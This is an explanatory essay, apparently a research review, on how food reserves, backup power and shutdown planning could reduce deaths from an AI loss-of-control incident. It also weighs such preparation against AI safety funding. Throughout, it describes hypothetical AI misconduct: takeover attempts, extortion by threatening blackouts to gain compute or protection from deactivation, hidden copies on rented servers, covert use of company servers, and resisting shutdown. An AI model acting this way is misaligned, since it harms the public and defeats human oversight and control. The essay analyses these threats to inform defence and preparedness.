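Preparation would help most if an AI tried to take over and failed, but destroyed a lot of infrastructure in the attempt. People would lose electricity, factories and trustworthy information, but sunlight would be unaffected. The measures for a long blackout would therefore apply, along with radio messages that towns can verify. Greenblatt points out that measures can reduce deaths from failed attempts even if they do not prevent a takeover in the long run.

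*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises based on an attack of this kind. Four groups of 11 to 14 people, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers in the same two-hour scenario. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack, spread around the world and were taking over factories.

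Many participants said resilient infrastructure would be vital to surviving such an attack and that the country would need secure communications and backup systems. They also thought the attack might already have fatally compromised existing systems, and that an effective response to an AI this widespread could be almost impossible. The exercise is good evidence of what experienced officials would ask for, but it did not test whether the backups would work, and the researchers had written the AI's rapid spread into the scenario.

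Not knowing who was responsible could be as dangerous as the damage. Some players suspected China, treated the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Others suspected a rogue AI and wanted China's help to lock down networks, but the players could not do both. An emergency link between governments that does not use the public internet might stop a failed takeover from becoming a nuclear war, in which case it would save more lives than any food store.

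Backups would have to be offline to survive the attack. People could not assume that the danger was over, because hidden copies of the AI might still be running on rented servers, and reconnecting the grid and the internet could restore their electricity and contacts. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments improve the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. If the weights never leave the developer, there are fewer places where a copy could be hiding after the attack.

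*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a more general case for this kind of preparation. Jackson argues that debate about AI has focused on abundance and extinction and neglected the many futures in between, where AI causes repeated damage. The ability to withstand and recover from disruption becomes more valuable as that damage gets worse and spreads more easily. Jackson writes about competition between companies and countries, so his paper only indirectly supports preparing for failed takeover attempts.

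### Threats against food and power

An AI that could not win outright might use threats instead. It could demand more computers, or legal protection from deactivation, and threaten to cut off a country's electricity if the government refused. Denkenberger argues that a more resilient society would give it less leverage. The government has reason to refuse if:

chance that the AI carries out the threat × harm if it does < harm from giving in

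Suppose an AI threatens to cause a three-month blackout, which would kill 500,000 people in an unprepared country and 50,000 in a prepared one. If the government sees a 50% chance that the AI will carry out the threat, the expected deaths from refusing its demands are 250,000 without preparation and 25,000 with it. If officials thought that giving in would eventually lead to 100,000 deaths, the unprepared government would give in and the prepared one would refuse. An AI that could work this out might not bother to threaten the prepared country. These numbers are invented, and a real government would struggle to estimate any of them.

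The German occupation of the Netherlands shows how rulers can use hunger against a population. In September 1944, Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the Allied advance. The occupiers brought in German staff to run the trains they needed, and blocked food shipments to western cities for about six weeks. After that, frozen canals and a lack of fuel kept supplies low, and around 20,000 people had died by the spring. Larger food stocks in the cities would have saved many of them, but the occupiers could also seize food.

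Scattered food stores would again be safer than central ones, unless the AI had soldiers or robots to collect the food. Communications matter because a town is more likely to hold out if it knows that others are doing the same. An AI could forge reports that everyone else had surrendered, but the signed messages described earlier would help towns reject them.

A misaligned AI could also respond by making a threat that the preparations do not cover. Biological weapons may be among the easiest tools for extortion to make, because they need much less industry than nuclear weapons. Denkenberger considers this route plausible and also worries about an AI hacking nuclear weapons, though that looks much harder. Months of food at home would weaken a threat to release a disease, if workers who had to go out also had good masks. Resilience can also limit what an AI gains by threatening a blackout,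 but it can't remove every kind of blackmail, because no reserve would help people near the target of a nuclear weapon.

### Slow capture and neglected survivors

An AI might also gain control without an attack, as institutions handed it more decisions. Shops would still have food throughout, as they might in a gradual economic disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people who delegate decisions may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or reverse the arrangement, so delegation is not in itself a loss of control. The danger is that people lose the ability to do these things.

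Most preparations for nuclear winter don't replace a government's lost authority, and some could strengthen an AI that had captured a government. A central ration database would give whoever ran it power over every household's rations. Digital signatures would not help, because they prove that an order came from the ministry but not that a person there decided to issue it. Karnofsky describes a similar problem inside companies, where AIs could appear to be doing their normal jobs while using the servers for their own purposes.

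The useful preparation is the ability to run essential services without AI. A minister who knows that engineers can run the power grid by hand can credibly threaten to remove an AI system from it. Otherwise, the minister may have to accept whatever the system does. Independent radio and paper records would help people notice if official figures no longer matched local conditions. But in a slow takeover there would be no obvious moment to start using these preparations, and an AI that responded to opposition could cut the budget for training people in manual work years before anyone needed those skills.

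An indifferent AI might take the land, energy and minerals it wanted and ignore people elsewhere. The survivors would lose trade and industry permanently, so a year's food would give them a year to learn to farm without either. Non-hybrid seed, draught animals, hand tools and leaf protein would be more useful than protein factories, which would compete with the AI for gas and electricity. Beckstead notes that more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already live without modern infrastructure. They would have the necessary skills but would still depend on their forests and rivers.

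Local equipment might last quite well, since the AI would have no reason to hunt for it unless the survivors got in its way. Environmental damage is a greater worry. Greenblatt mentions the possibility that an AI's industry could boil the oceans, even if the AI kept some people alive in a shelter. If that happened, nobody outside could grow food, and the people inside would eat only what the AI supplied.

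### How much the AI needs human workers

The value of preparation depends both on how strong the AI is and on whether it can maintain its own machines.

| | Still needs human workers | Can maintain its own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Could lose an open conflict | Helps most: people can refuse to work and still eat | Helps people survive attacks and repair the damage |
| Would win an open conflict | Helps a little: the AI has reason to feed workers but could seize the stores | Almost no benefit unless the AI leaves survivors |

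Today's AI depends on people to repair power lines, deliver spare parts and make chips. If those workers had their own food and water, they could refuse for months to help a misaligned AI. But the AI might offer some of them large rewards or threaten their families, and it would need only enough workers to keep a few sites running.

A misaligned AI might not immediately need people to maintain its hardware. When Meta trained a large AI model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. If each interruption had meant the permanent loss of one chip, about 6% would fail each year, and roughly two-thirds would still work after six years. A gas power station would probably stop much sooner without fuel and maintenance, but a data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might keep running after many people had run out of food, so waiting for an AI to break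 down would be risky.

Robots could further reduce a misaligned AI's dependence on human workers. RAND warns that millions of robots may be one software update away from serving a hostile AI. Most current robots do narrow jobs, and a machine that moves boxes in a warehouse can't replace an electrical transformer. As more capable robots spread, workers will lose the power to stop an AI by refusing to work. Grain stores that take ten years to build might be ready too late to support workers who refuse, but within months governments could prepare a plan to feed essential workers.

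## Shutting down networks or power to stop an AI

If people lost control of an AI, a government might try to stop it by shutting down the data centres, networks or power supplies it runs on. Hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries depend on the same networks and power, so a large shutdown could kill many people, and leaders might hesitate until it was too late. Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, argues that reserves of food and power would make leaders more willing to act. If he is right, preparing for a long blackout could help prevent an AI takeover, although some AI systems might be too capable for any shutdown to stop.

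### How reserves could reduce the risk

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, concentrates on cases where people could still regain control, but at an extreme cost. The argument has four steps:

1. Authorities can contain the AI by closing infrastructure it needs.
2. The closure would also harm people, so leaders who expected a catastrophe might refuse to order it.
3. Reserves of food, medicine and power would reduce the harm.
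4. Leaders who knew this would be more likely to give the order when it was necessary.

Reserves therefore reduce the risk from AI indirectly, by changing what people decide. Gruetzemacher treats them separately from security measures that act on the machines, such as designing robots to stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation.

He sorts responses into three classes, according to how much infrastructure authorities have to close.

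| Class | What authorities close | What people lose | Preparations that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Some online services | Few needed |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, robots | Many payments, deliveries and communications | Paper ration lists, offline payments, shortwave radio |
| 2 | Power supplies and factories over a wide area | Nearly everything that needs electricity | Food and water at home, fuel for hospitals, redirected animal feed, hand tools |

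(The last column applies the preparations described in earlier sections.)

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, many AI systems might interact too quickly for people to follow, so he recommends automatic cut-outs, similar to the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. If an AI were working to undermine human control, officials would instead take one step at a time, with more senior approval for each, and keep every measure in place until they had confirmed the danger was over. Reserves can influence the decision to shut systems down only when people make it, so this benefit applies mainly to an AI that resists.

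The shutdown would have to last until engineers had removed the AI, and nobody knows how long that would take. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for just a few days could severely disrupt supply chains. He mentions the possibility of restoring power but leaving the networks off. Water pumps, cold stores and flour mills could then run again, leaving communications, payments and deliveries as the main problems.

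Gruetzemacher calls food probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already worked out how to feed people after a catastrophe. But he says no country has acted on their findings, which fits poorly with his claim that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. After a Class 2 shutdown, fuel would also be more urgent than food, because many hospitals and water plants would run out of it within days, while grain would still be plentiful. He names medicines and energy as other priorities, including natural gas in cold countries in winter. If the shutdown lasted months, food would matter more, and the measures for a long blackout would apply.

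### What a shutdown would cost society

The most detailed look at extreme measures is RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). Vermeer considers an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. He examines three responses the United States might be able to attempt quickly by itself: shutting down the global internet, using nuclear weapons to create electromagnetic pulses, and releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one.

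An internet shutdown would disrupt industrial controls, banks, emergency services, traffic systems and armed forces. Vermeer expects massive economic harm if countries have not prepared. He also expects significant harm to people, depending on which services fail and for how long, but does not estimate deaths.

The pulses would do far more damage, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer adds that a pulse should damage the AI's ability to threaten people more than it damages people's ability to keep fighting back. A specialised AI program would do less harm to infrastructure, but nobody has built one for this purpose, and it might also get out of control.

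Vermeer concludes that none of the three would be a reliable solution. Where officials know which sites to target, he thinks it would probably be better to cut power to a region or a cluster of data centres. He also recommends that countries and companies plan together before a crisis, and he places the most emphasis on preventing one. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

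A planned power cut has a large advantage over a pulse or an attack because the equipment survives. Engineers could choose the order in which they disconnected customers, leave hospitals and water plants until last, and keep the stations needed for a black start ready. Backup generators and radios would also still work, whereas a pulse could destroy many of the preparations meant to make it survivable.

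### When a shutdown would save lives

Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities should close infrastructure only when the AI threatens at least as much damage as the closure would cause. A simple formula adds the uncertainty. A shutdown saves lives on average if:

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance of a lasting takeover if nobody acts, q is the chance that the shutdown prevents it, L is the number of lives at stake, and C is the number of deaths the shutdown causes. Dividing both sides by q × L gives the lowest value of p that justifies acting:

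p > C ÷ (q × L)

Suppose a takeover would kill all 8 billion people and a worldwide shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing it. If the shutdown would kill 400 million people, the threshold is 400 million ÷ (0.5 × 8 billion), or 10%. If better food and water supplies cut the deaths to 40 million, the threshold falls to 1%. These death tolls are illustrative, since neither Gruetzemacher nor Vermeer provides any.

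The result depends heavily on whether the shutdown would work.

| Chance that the shutdown works (q) | Threshold if it kills 400 million | Threshold if it kills 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% |
| 1% | Never worthwhile | 50% |

If Vermeer's doubts are justified, the lower rows are more realistic for a worldwide shutdown. An unprepared government with a 5% chance of success could not justify a shutdown even if it were certain that a takeover was coming, because the shutdown would on average kill as many people as it saved. A prepared government with the same chance of success could justify one if the probability of a takeover were above 10%. Preparation therefore matters even when a shutdown will probably fail, but it cannot justify a shutdown that has no chance of working.

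The other two numbers are just as hard to estimate. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, which would halve L and double every threshold. Someone who also cares about future generations, or about people keeping control of their own affairs, would want a lower threshold than one based only on deaths. C should include only the additional deaths from a shutdown. If the AI had already blacked out half a country, disconnecting that half would cause few more.

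The formula also conflicts with one of Gruetzemacher's conditions. He says a Class 2 shutdown requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real. If leaders take that to mean 90%, and q is 50%, their confidence would already be far above both thresholds, so cutting the deaths from 400 million to 40 million would not change what they should do. It would still save 360 million people during the shutdown, but it would prevent more takeovers only if leaders became willing to act on less evidence. Gruetzemacher accepts that such high confidence may take too long to reach, so leaders might have to decide without it.

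### More shutdowns on false alarms

Acting on less evidence leads to more unnecessary shutdowns. If leaders ordered a shutdown whenever they thought the chance of a takeover was 1%, and their estimates were accurate, about 99 out of 100 shutdowns would occur when no takeover was going to happen.

Suppose officials put the chance of a takeover at 5%, and q is 50%. An unprepared government, which needs 10%, would wait. A prepared government, which needs 1%, would order the shutdown and lose 40 million people. It would still face half of the original risk, so its expected deaths would be:

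40 million + (0.05 × 0.5 × 8 billion) = 240 million

| Government | Expected deaths if the real chance is 5% | Expected deaths if the real chance is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared, does not act | 400 million | 40 million |
| Prepared, orders a shutdown | 240 million | 60 million |

If officials' estimate of the danger is right, preparation saves 160 million lives on average. But in 95 of 100 such cases, the shutdown kills 40 million people to stop a catastrophe that would not have happened. If officials have overestimated the danger tenfold, preparation causes 20 million more deaths on average, because it leads them to order a shutdown they should have avoided.

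An unprepared government can also make mistakes, and each of its shutdowns would kill ten times as many people, which partly answers this objection. Total deaths from false alarms would rise only if preparation made false alarms more than ten times as common. That might happen if officials often received warnings in the 1% to 10% range, but nobody knows how common those would be. A hostile country could also fake signs of a rogue AI to trick its rival into turning off its own power.

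Starting with small steps would limit the harm from a mistake. Isolating one data centre for a day on weak evidence might cost some money and cause some inconvenience, but it could give investigators time to check the warning before anyone closed a power station. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 shutdowns because a false alarm would do so much damage.

A proposed British law contains some safeguards of this kind. *Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026), named after the Labour MP who put it forward, would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems that they run. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

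- something has compromised important networks or information systems;
- an AI run by a data centre has caused or contributed to the problem;
- the result is a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed a site themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation. Before reopening, operators would have to investigate what had happened.

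Most of these checks apply after the shutdown. They could discourage a minister from acting carelessly and compensate a company for lost business, which is reasonable for data centres but would be much less adequate for a power cut that killed patients in the first week. "Reasonable grounds" is a far lower standard than the near certainty that Gruetzemacher wants for Class 2, but the amendment covers only data centres and their AI systems, so it does not authorise a national blackout.

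### Would leaders trust the reserves?

A leader's decision depends on the death toll the leader expects, which may be quite different from the real one. Suppose advisers say that a food plan would cut deaths from 400 million to 40 million, but the president thinks it has only a 50% chance of working. The expected toll is then 220 million, and with q at 50% the threshold falls only to 5.5%. The president's doubt would halve the plan's effect on the decision, even if the plan was excellent.

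Gruetzemacher is also unsure whether US government plans would cope with losing critical infrastructure nationwide. He compares them with plans to keep the government running after a disaster, which he thinks deserve scepticism.

Officials in RAND's exercises had similar problems, because they wanted to act but could not predict the consequences. Smith and colleagues report that players expected their emergency measures to have significant effects on society and the economy, and asked for more detail about them. In all four exercises, players questioned whether the United States could shut down networked machines on a wide scale. They would have preferred to turn off only the riskiest systems, but did not know which those were or what to take offline first. Some wanted physical switches and manual backups built into the machines. Concerns about security and civil rights came up in two of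 the exercises.

Drills could reduce this uncertainty more cheaply than larger reserves. The British amendment would require data centres to hold regular emergency exercises and keep secure channels for receiving a shutdown order, but it contains no similar requirements for the people who would lose services. The week-long food trial suggested earlier would give a sceptical leader measured results, including a list of what went wrong.

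### One country acting alone

The British government opposed a shutdown power in September 2026. The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*, agreed that turning off access in an emergency would do little to protect the public from more powerful systems built in the United States.

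This is a strong objection if the dangerous AI runs abroad, because q would then be close to zero however much food Britain had stored. It is weaker if the AI runs in British data centres. Closing them could stop a local attack or slow a wider one, and other countries might reasonably expect Britain to do it. National authority to close data centres would then be part of a joint response.

Britain has since begun trying to influence what happens abroad. In October the government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw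 a line in the sand*, 2026). Neither step is an agreement on who would shut down what in an emergency.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a country could manage a major incident involving AI systems spread across borders only if other countries cooperated or it violated their sovereignty. A joint plan would have to cover reserves of food and backup power as well as the shutdown itself. If only rich countries had these reserves, an agreed network shutdown could interrupt grain shipments to people in poor countries who had no say in the decision. Leaders who counted only deaths at home would also be too willing to order a shutdown. For example, shutting down the internet might cut a country's own expected deaths to 1 million but kill 50 million people elsewhere. Sharing grain and emergency radios in advance would reduce those deaths and give poorer governments a reason to take part.

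### Would reserves deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher claims that resilience could also discourage an AI from attempting a takeover. If society can cope without its infrastructure, leaders' threat to shut it down becomes more credible, and the AI is less sure whether its plan would succeed. This could work as in the earlier example of an AI that expects to be replaced, where lowering its chance of success from 10% to 4% made waiting the better choice.

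Gruetzemacher supports the claim by reasoning, without experiments. Deterrence requires an AI that compares its chances before acting, knows about the reserves and believes that leaders would use them. An AI that misjudged any of these could attack anyway, and he warns that one expecting its developers to replace it soon could too. Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents, in which no AI is planning a takeover.

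Deterrence also conflicts with secrecy, because a grain store can deter only attackers who know about it, and publicising it makes it easier to find. Governments could publish the size of their reserves and the results of drills but keep the locations secret. Still, the evidence for deterrence is so thin that deterrence should not affect how much they spend. The reason to store food and water is that they would save lives in a shutdown or an ordinary blackout.

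### Backups that keep the AI running

Some of the preparations could make a shutdown harder. A microgrid that keeps a town supplied when the national grid is off could also supply the town's data centre. Vermeer finds that the internet is difficult to shut down because it has so many alternative routes, but people want those routes during a storm or a war. If a government paid for more spare capacity without considering who would use it, it could lower both q and C, and halving both would leave the threshold for acting unchanged.

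| Preparation | Does it also help to keep an AI running? | Design that favours people |
|---|---|---|
| Grain, seed, hand mills and hand pumps | No | Stores close to the people who would use them |
| Generators at hospitals and water plants | Very little | Separate wiring for any computer rooms |
| Wood gas from car engines | Very little | Engines placed at clinics and wells |
| Town microgrids | Possibly | Data centres on their own circuit, with a manual switch |
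| Large reactors and grid batteries | Yes | Physical controls that let staff choose which customers to supply |
| Shortwave radio | Very little, because it is slow | Printed messages and signatures |
| Satellite internet and extra cables | Yes | Agreed ways to restrict traffic in an emergency |

A large AI data centre can use 100 megawatts or more, as much as 125 hospitals like the one in the earlier fuel example, so backup systems sized for wards, wells and bakeries could not support it. But a smaller computer room could run on the power that a hospital uses, so operators need to be able to turn off computers and pumps separately.

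Separate circuits could also prevent more deaths than a food reserve would. If operators can disconnect a cluster of data centres while the surrounding towns keep their electricity, most people will not need the reserve. Gruetzemacher suggests that every large power source should have a rapid shutdown control that people can operate physically and nobody can override through a computer network. At least two people would have to authorise a restart in person. These switches would need protection from saboteurs, who could use them to cause the blackout that the other preparations are meant to prevent.

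Hospitals keep patient records in data centres, and shops and food distributors use them to track stock and take payments. Separate wiring would keep a hospital powered after the data centres closed, but its staff would also need local copies of prescriptions and allergies, and food distributors would need their paper records. Without these, even a carefully targeted shutdown could delay treatment and leave distributors unable to locate food.

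## Studies that compare this preparation with spending on AI safety

Food stores, backup power and shutdown drills cost money that donors could spend on AI safety instead. David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg, Ross Tieman and Joshua Pearce have tried to calculate which would do more good. The 2021 paper by Denkenberger and colleagues that proposed the backup radio network covers infrastructure loss, and *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) covers nuclear winter and other harvest failures. Both papers find that the first money spent on preparation would almost certainly do more good than adding to an AI safety budget of $3 billion. The case for further spending on preparation is weaker, and all the results rest on guesses about the distant future.

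### How the models work

Both papers measure benefit as a share of humanity's long-term potential, which includes people who might live millions of years from now. In simplified form:

benefit per dollar = chance of disaster per year × years the preparation lasts × share of potential lost × share of that loss prevented ÷ cost

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, so the researchers used the Monte Carlo method:

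1. They gave each input a range of plausible values.
2. A computer picked one value from each range and calculated the benefit per dollar of preparation.
3. It did the same for AI safety.
4. It repeated this 32,000 times and counted how often preparation came out ahead.

If preparation wins in 28,160 runs, the paper reports 88% confidence. That figure depends entirely on the ranges the researchers chose.

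Each paper has two versions of the model. Sandberg chose the inputs for one. In the paper on infrastructure loss, the other version relies partly on input from the audience at a 2018 conference of effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good). In the paper on food, it relies partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes.

| Average input | Infrastructure, poll | Infrastructure, Sandberg | Food, survey | Food, Sandberg |
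|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster per year | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Potential lost if it happens | 16% | 7% | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 40% | 3% | 30% | 20% |
| Years the preparation lasts | 25 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million | $40 million |

(The disasters here are a near-total loss of industry worldwide and a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. The models also include smaller disasters that cut industry or harvests by about 10%.)

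Multiplying Sandberg's averages for infrastructure loss gives a benefit of about 0.004% of humanity's potential for $50 million. The poll's averages give about 0.5% for $30 million, more than 200 times as much per dollar. The two estimates differ most in how much of the harm preparation would prevent, 40% or 3%.

The 2022 paper estimates the average loss from an AI catastrophe at roughly 5% of humanity's potential. It assumes that about 500 researchers will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Each new researcher costs $6 million over a career and attracts others to the field. Using these averages, spending $50 million would save about 0.009% of humanity's potential, roughly twice Sandberg's figure for infrastructure preparation.

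### The first dollar and the last

Both papers assume that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the total already spent, so the first projects are worth far more than later ones. When the papers came out, direct spending on infrastructure loss was under $100,000, and direct spending on resilient foods was under $1 million.

The table shows the confidence that a dollar spent on preparation does more good than a dollar spent on AI safety. The figures in brackets compare the average benefits, so 20× means that preparation does 20 times as much good per dollar on average.

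| Model | Next dollar at the time | Average over the whole programme | Last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, poll | Over 99% (5,000×) | 95% (100×) | 88% (20×) |
| Infrastructure, Sandberg | 99% (20×) | 76% (0.2×) | 50% (0.05×) |
| Food, survey | 98% (400×) | 92% (20×) | 84% (6×) |
| Food, Sandberg | 99% (100×) | 97% (10×) | 93% (4×) |

(The last dollar is the 30 millionth in the infrastructure poll model, the 50 millionth in Sandberg's and the 100 millionth for food. The food paper's abstract gives slightly different confidences: 99% for the next dollar in both models, and 86% and 95% for the last.)

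Sandberg's 50% confidence figure favours neither option, but on average the last dollar does 20 times more good in AI safety. The two measures differ because a small number of runs give AI safety an enormous return. Those runs greatly raise its average, but each counts only once towards the confidence figure. The ratios are the better guide for a donor who wants to do the most good on average.

The ratios can also be used to estimate when a donor should stop funding this preparation. In Sandberg's infrastructure model, the next dollar after $100,000 of spending was 20 times better than a dollar spent on AI safety, so the advantage would disappear at about $2 million. In the poll model, it would last until about $500 million. Both models support cheap early work, such as collecting instructions for making hand tools, but only the poll model supports a $30 million programme.

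To test the result for the next dollar, the researchers moved inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AI safety became the better use of that dollar. This took seven inputs in the infrastructure poll model and four in Sandberg's infrastructure model. For food, it took three inputs in the poll model and five in Sandberg's.

### What has changed since 2022

The papers' inputs predate most of the rise in AI capability and funding. The 2021 paper describes existing AI as generally limited to one task, such as playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the 2022 paper puts AI safety funding at about $10 million a year. In a 2026 online discussion, *Introducing Impact List*, Denkenberger said he expects spending on AI safety to go far beyond $3 billion, which would reduce the value of each extra dollar there. He also thinks that AI and the war in Ukraine have increased the yearly risk of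 nuclear war, and that AI has made engineered pandemics more likely.

Other changes favour AI safety. ALLFED has spent more money, so the figures for the next dollar are out of date, as Denkenberger accepts. Many people also now expect very advanced AI much sooner. If it either destroyed humanity or made food disasters easy to survive, earlier preparations would stop mattering. Sandberg assumes that food preparations stay useful for 75 years, and cutting this to 10 would reduce the last dollar's advantage from 4× to about 0.5×. Raising the expected loss from AI from 5% to 20% would divide every ratio by about four.

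Denkenberger thinks these changes roughly cancel out. They might, but he offered this as a judgement and did not present a new run of the models.

### Two disasters in separate universes

The models treat AI and the loss of food or power as rival causes, which is their biggest gap for judging whether preparation helps against AI. The 2022 paper compares this to studying "two separate universes", one with an AI catastrophe and one with a blocked sun, and acknowledges that in reality each disaster would affect the other.

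The infrastructure paper includes coordinated cyberattacks, and the 2019 draft by Denkenberger and colleagues adds a virus that uses narrow AI (AI built for a limited task). Both also mention a deliberate power cut to stop a rogue AI. But neither separately estimates how much AI adds to the chance of infrastructure loss.

The models count only extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential as an AI catastrophe. They therefore leave out a failed takeover that wrecks the power grid, which is one of the cases where food and backup power would help most. If AI-enabled attacks doubled Sandberg's 0.09% yearly chance of a global loss, the benefit of preparing for it would double too. Including those attacks would also make the comparison less clear-cut, because AI safety work could reduce the same losses by preventing some of the attacks.

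### How a famine could lead to worse AI

The papers do include one link between the two causes, in which a disaster today affects the AI that people build later:

1. A catastrophe kills many people, and the survivors live through hunger, violence or dictatorship.
2. Their values get worse. They might become less willing to trust outsiders, for example, or more willing to accept cruelty.
3. They or their descendants build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do every human task at least as well as people can.
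4. The AGI follows those values and makes them permanent.

Preparation would help at the first step by preventing some of the hunger and conflict, even if stored food did nothing against the AI itself.

The models don't include a separate probability that nuclear war leads to worse values in AI. The survey asked researchers how much of humanity's potential a nuclear war would destroy, and listed "worse values being placed into artificial general intelligence" among the possible reasons. Denkenberger had added this path and the risk of worldwide totalitarianism to his model in an earlier forum post, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*. His previous version counted only a permanent collapse of civilisation. The advantage of food over AI safety rose about tenfold with the update, and he attributed most of the rise to the larger long-term harm, so much of the case for food may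 depend on paths that nobody has measured.

This path is also more likely after some disasters than others. According to the infrastructure paper, losing industry would greatly delay AGI, so the bad values might have faded by the time anyone built it. A famine that left chip factories and data centres running would leave much less time for values to recover. Trauma also doesn't always make values worse. For example, governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights three years after the Second World War.

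### What the evaluators said

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, asked three people to assess *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Anca Hanea, a specialist in modelling uncertainty, gave it an overall rating of 80 out of 100. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist who disclosed that Sandberg was a friend, gave it 65 and said he was not qualified to judge the methods. The third evaluator gave it 40, and praised the paper's importance but made the most detailed criticisms.

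The first criticism was that comparing food with AI safety can make a mediocre food programme look excellent if the case for AI safety is weak. The evaluator would have preferred to compare each with doing nothing. The authors replied that they had chosen AI safety because many people consider AI the greatest threat, and that they wanted more money for food without taking it from AI safety. The 2019 infrastructure draft similarly says that AI safety is more important and should receive more money in total.

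The evaluator also objected to the survey. The researchers sent it to 32 people and eight replied, including two of the paper's authors. According to the paper, four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED. Denkenberger's earlier post reported seven replies and an average loss of 17% from a full-scale nuclear war, compared with 42% in the published paper. One extra reply could not raise the average that far, so other answers or the method must also have changed. The evaluator called Sandberg's model another survey with a single respondent. The authors answered that Sandberg had not seen the survey model's inputs.

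The most damaging criticism was about cost. The evaluator found it absurd that about $86 million of research could prevent some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, and said the estimate seemed to leave out raw materials and assume that supply chains would survive. The authors agreed that their figure was probably too low and said they had since raised it. If the true cost were ten times higher, preparation's average advantage over AI safety spending would fall from 20× to 2× in the survey model and disappear in Sandberg's model.

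Two other criticisms remain largely unanswered. The paper values benefits in the distant future as highly as benefits today, and the authors said that testing other assumptions would be valuable future work. The evaluator also doubted that early spending is so valuable, since a half-developed food might save nobody. The authors replied that cheap early research can show which foods are worth developing. This reply is reasonable but doesn't establish how quickly the value of extra spending falls.

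Hanea asked whether hidden factors might link the food and AI models. The authors named several, including AI in nuclear command systems, the destruction of chip factories and greater pressure to use autonomous machines after a war. They said modelling these links properly was beyond the paper's scope.

### Outside estimates and a smaller budget

The 2026 discussion began as an argument over how to classify ALLFED on Impact List, a website that ranks philanthropists by the estimated good their donations do. The site had listed ALLFED under disaster relief, and Denkenberger argued that the organisation belonged closer to work on existential risk from AI, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The site's creator then had two AI models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable, produce a separate estimate.

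The site's estimate of long-term benefits relied on a calculation by Marie Buhl of the research group Rethink Priorities. Buhl had estimated that a pilot programme to expand food production quickly would cost about $260 million for each 0.01% cut in existential risk. The various estimates differ widely when converted to the same unit.

| Estimate | Cost of cutting existential risk by one in a million |
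|---|---|
| Resilient foods, 2022 paper | Roughly $5,000 to $20,000 |
| AI safety, Impact List | $1.2 million |
| AI safety, median in the papers | $2.5 million |
| Food pilot programme, Buhl | $2.6 million |
| Donation to a resilient-food organisation, Impact List | About $7.8 million |

Buhl's cost estimate for food preparation is more than 100 times the paper's, which makes preparation about as cost-effective as AI safety. Denkenberger himself said that outside analyses put the two closer to equal. But Buhl spent only 15 to 20 hours on the estimate, and its 70% confidence interval runs from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion for each 0.01%.

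Impact List assumed that a donation to an organisation such as ALLFED would achieve a third as much per dollar as Buhl's programme. Denkenberger objected that ALLFED had received little money, so its next projects should achieve more per dollar than a large programme. He gave the example of growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions, which costs far less than a pilot factory. He also thought ALLFED's pandemic work might be especially valuable. These are fair objections, though he has an obvious interest in the answer.

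The two causes have competed for money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided most of ALLFED's income for years. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that it would receive far less because the fund was shifting its priorities towards AI safety. Denkenberger asked donors for help in *ALLFED emergency appeal* in 2025, and ALLFED set a target of $800,000 to avoid cutting half its programmes. It still had to halve its budget, and it reduced its team in June 2025.

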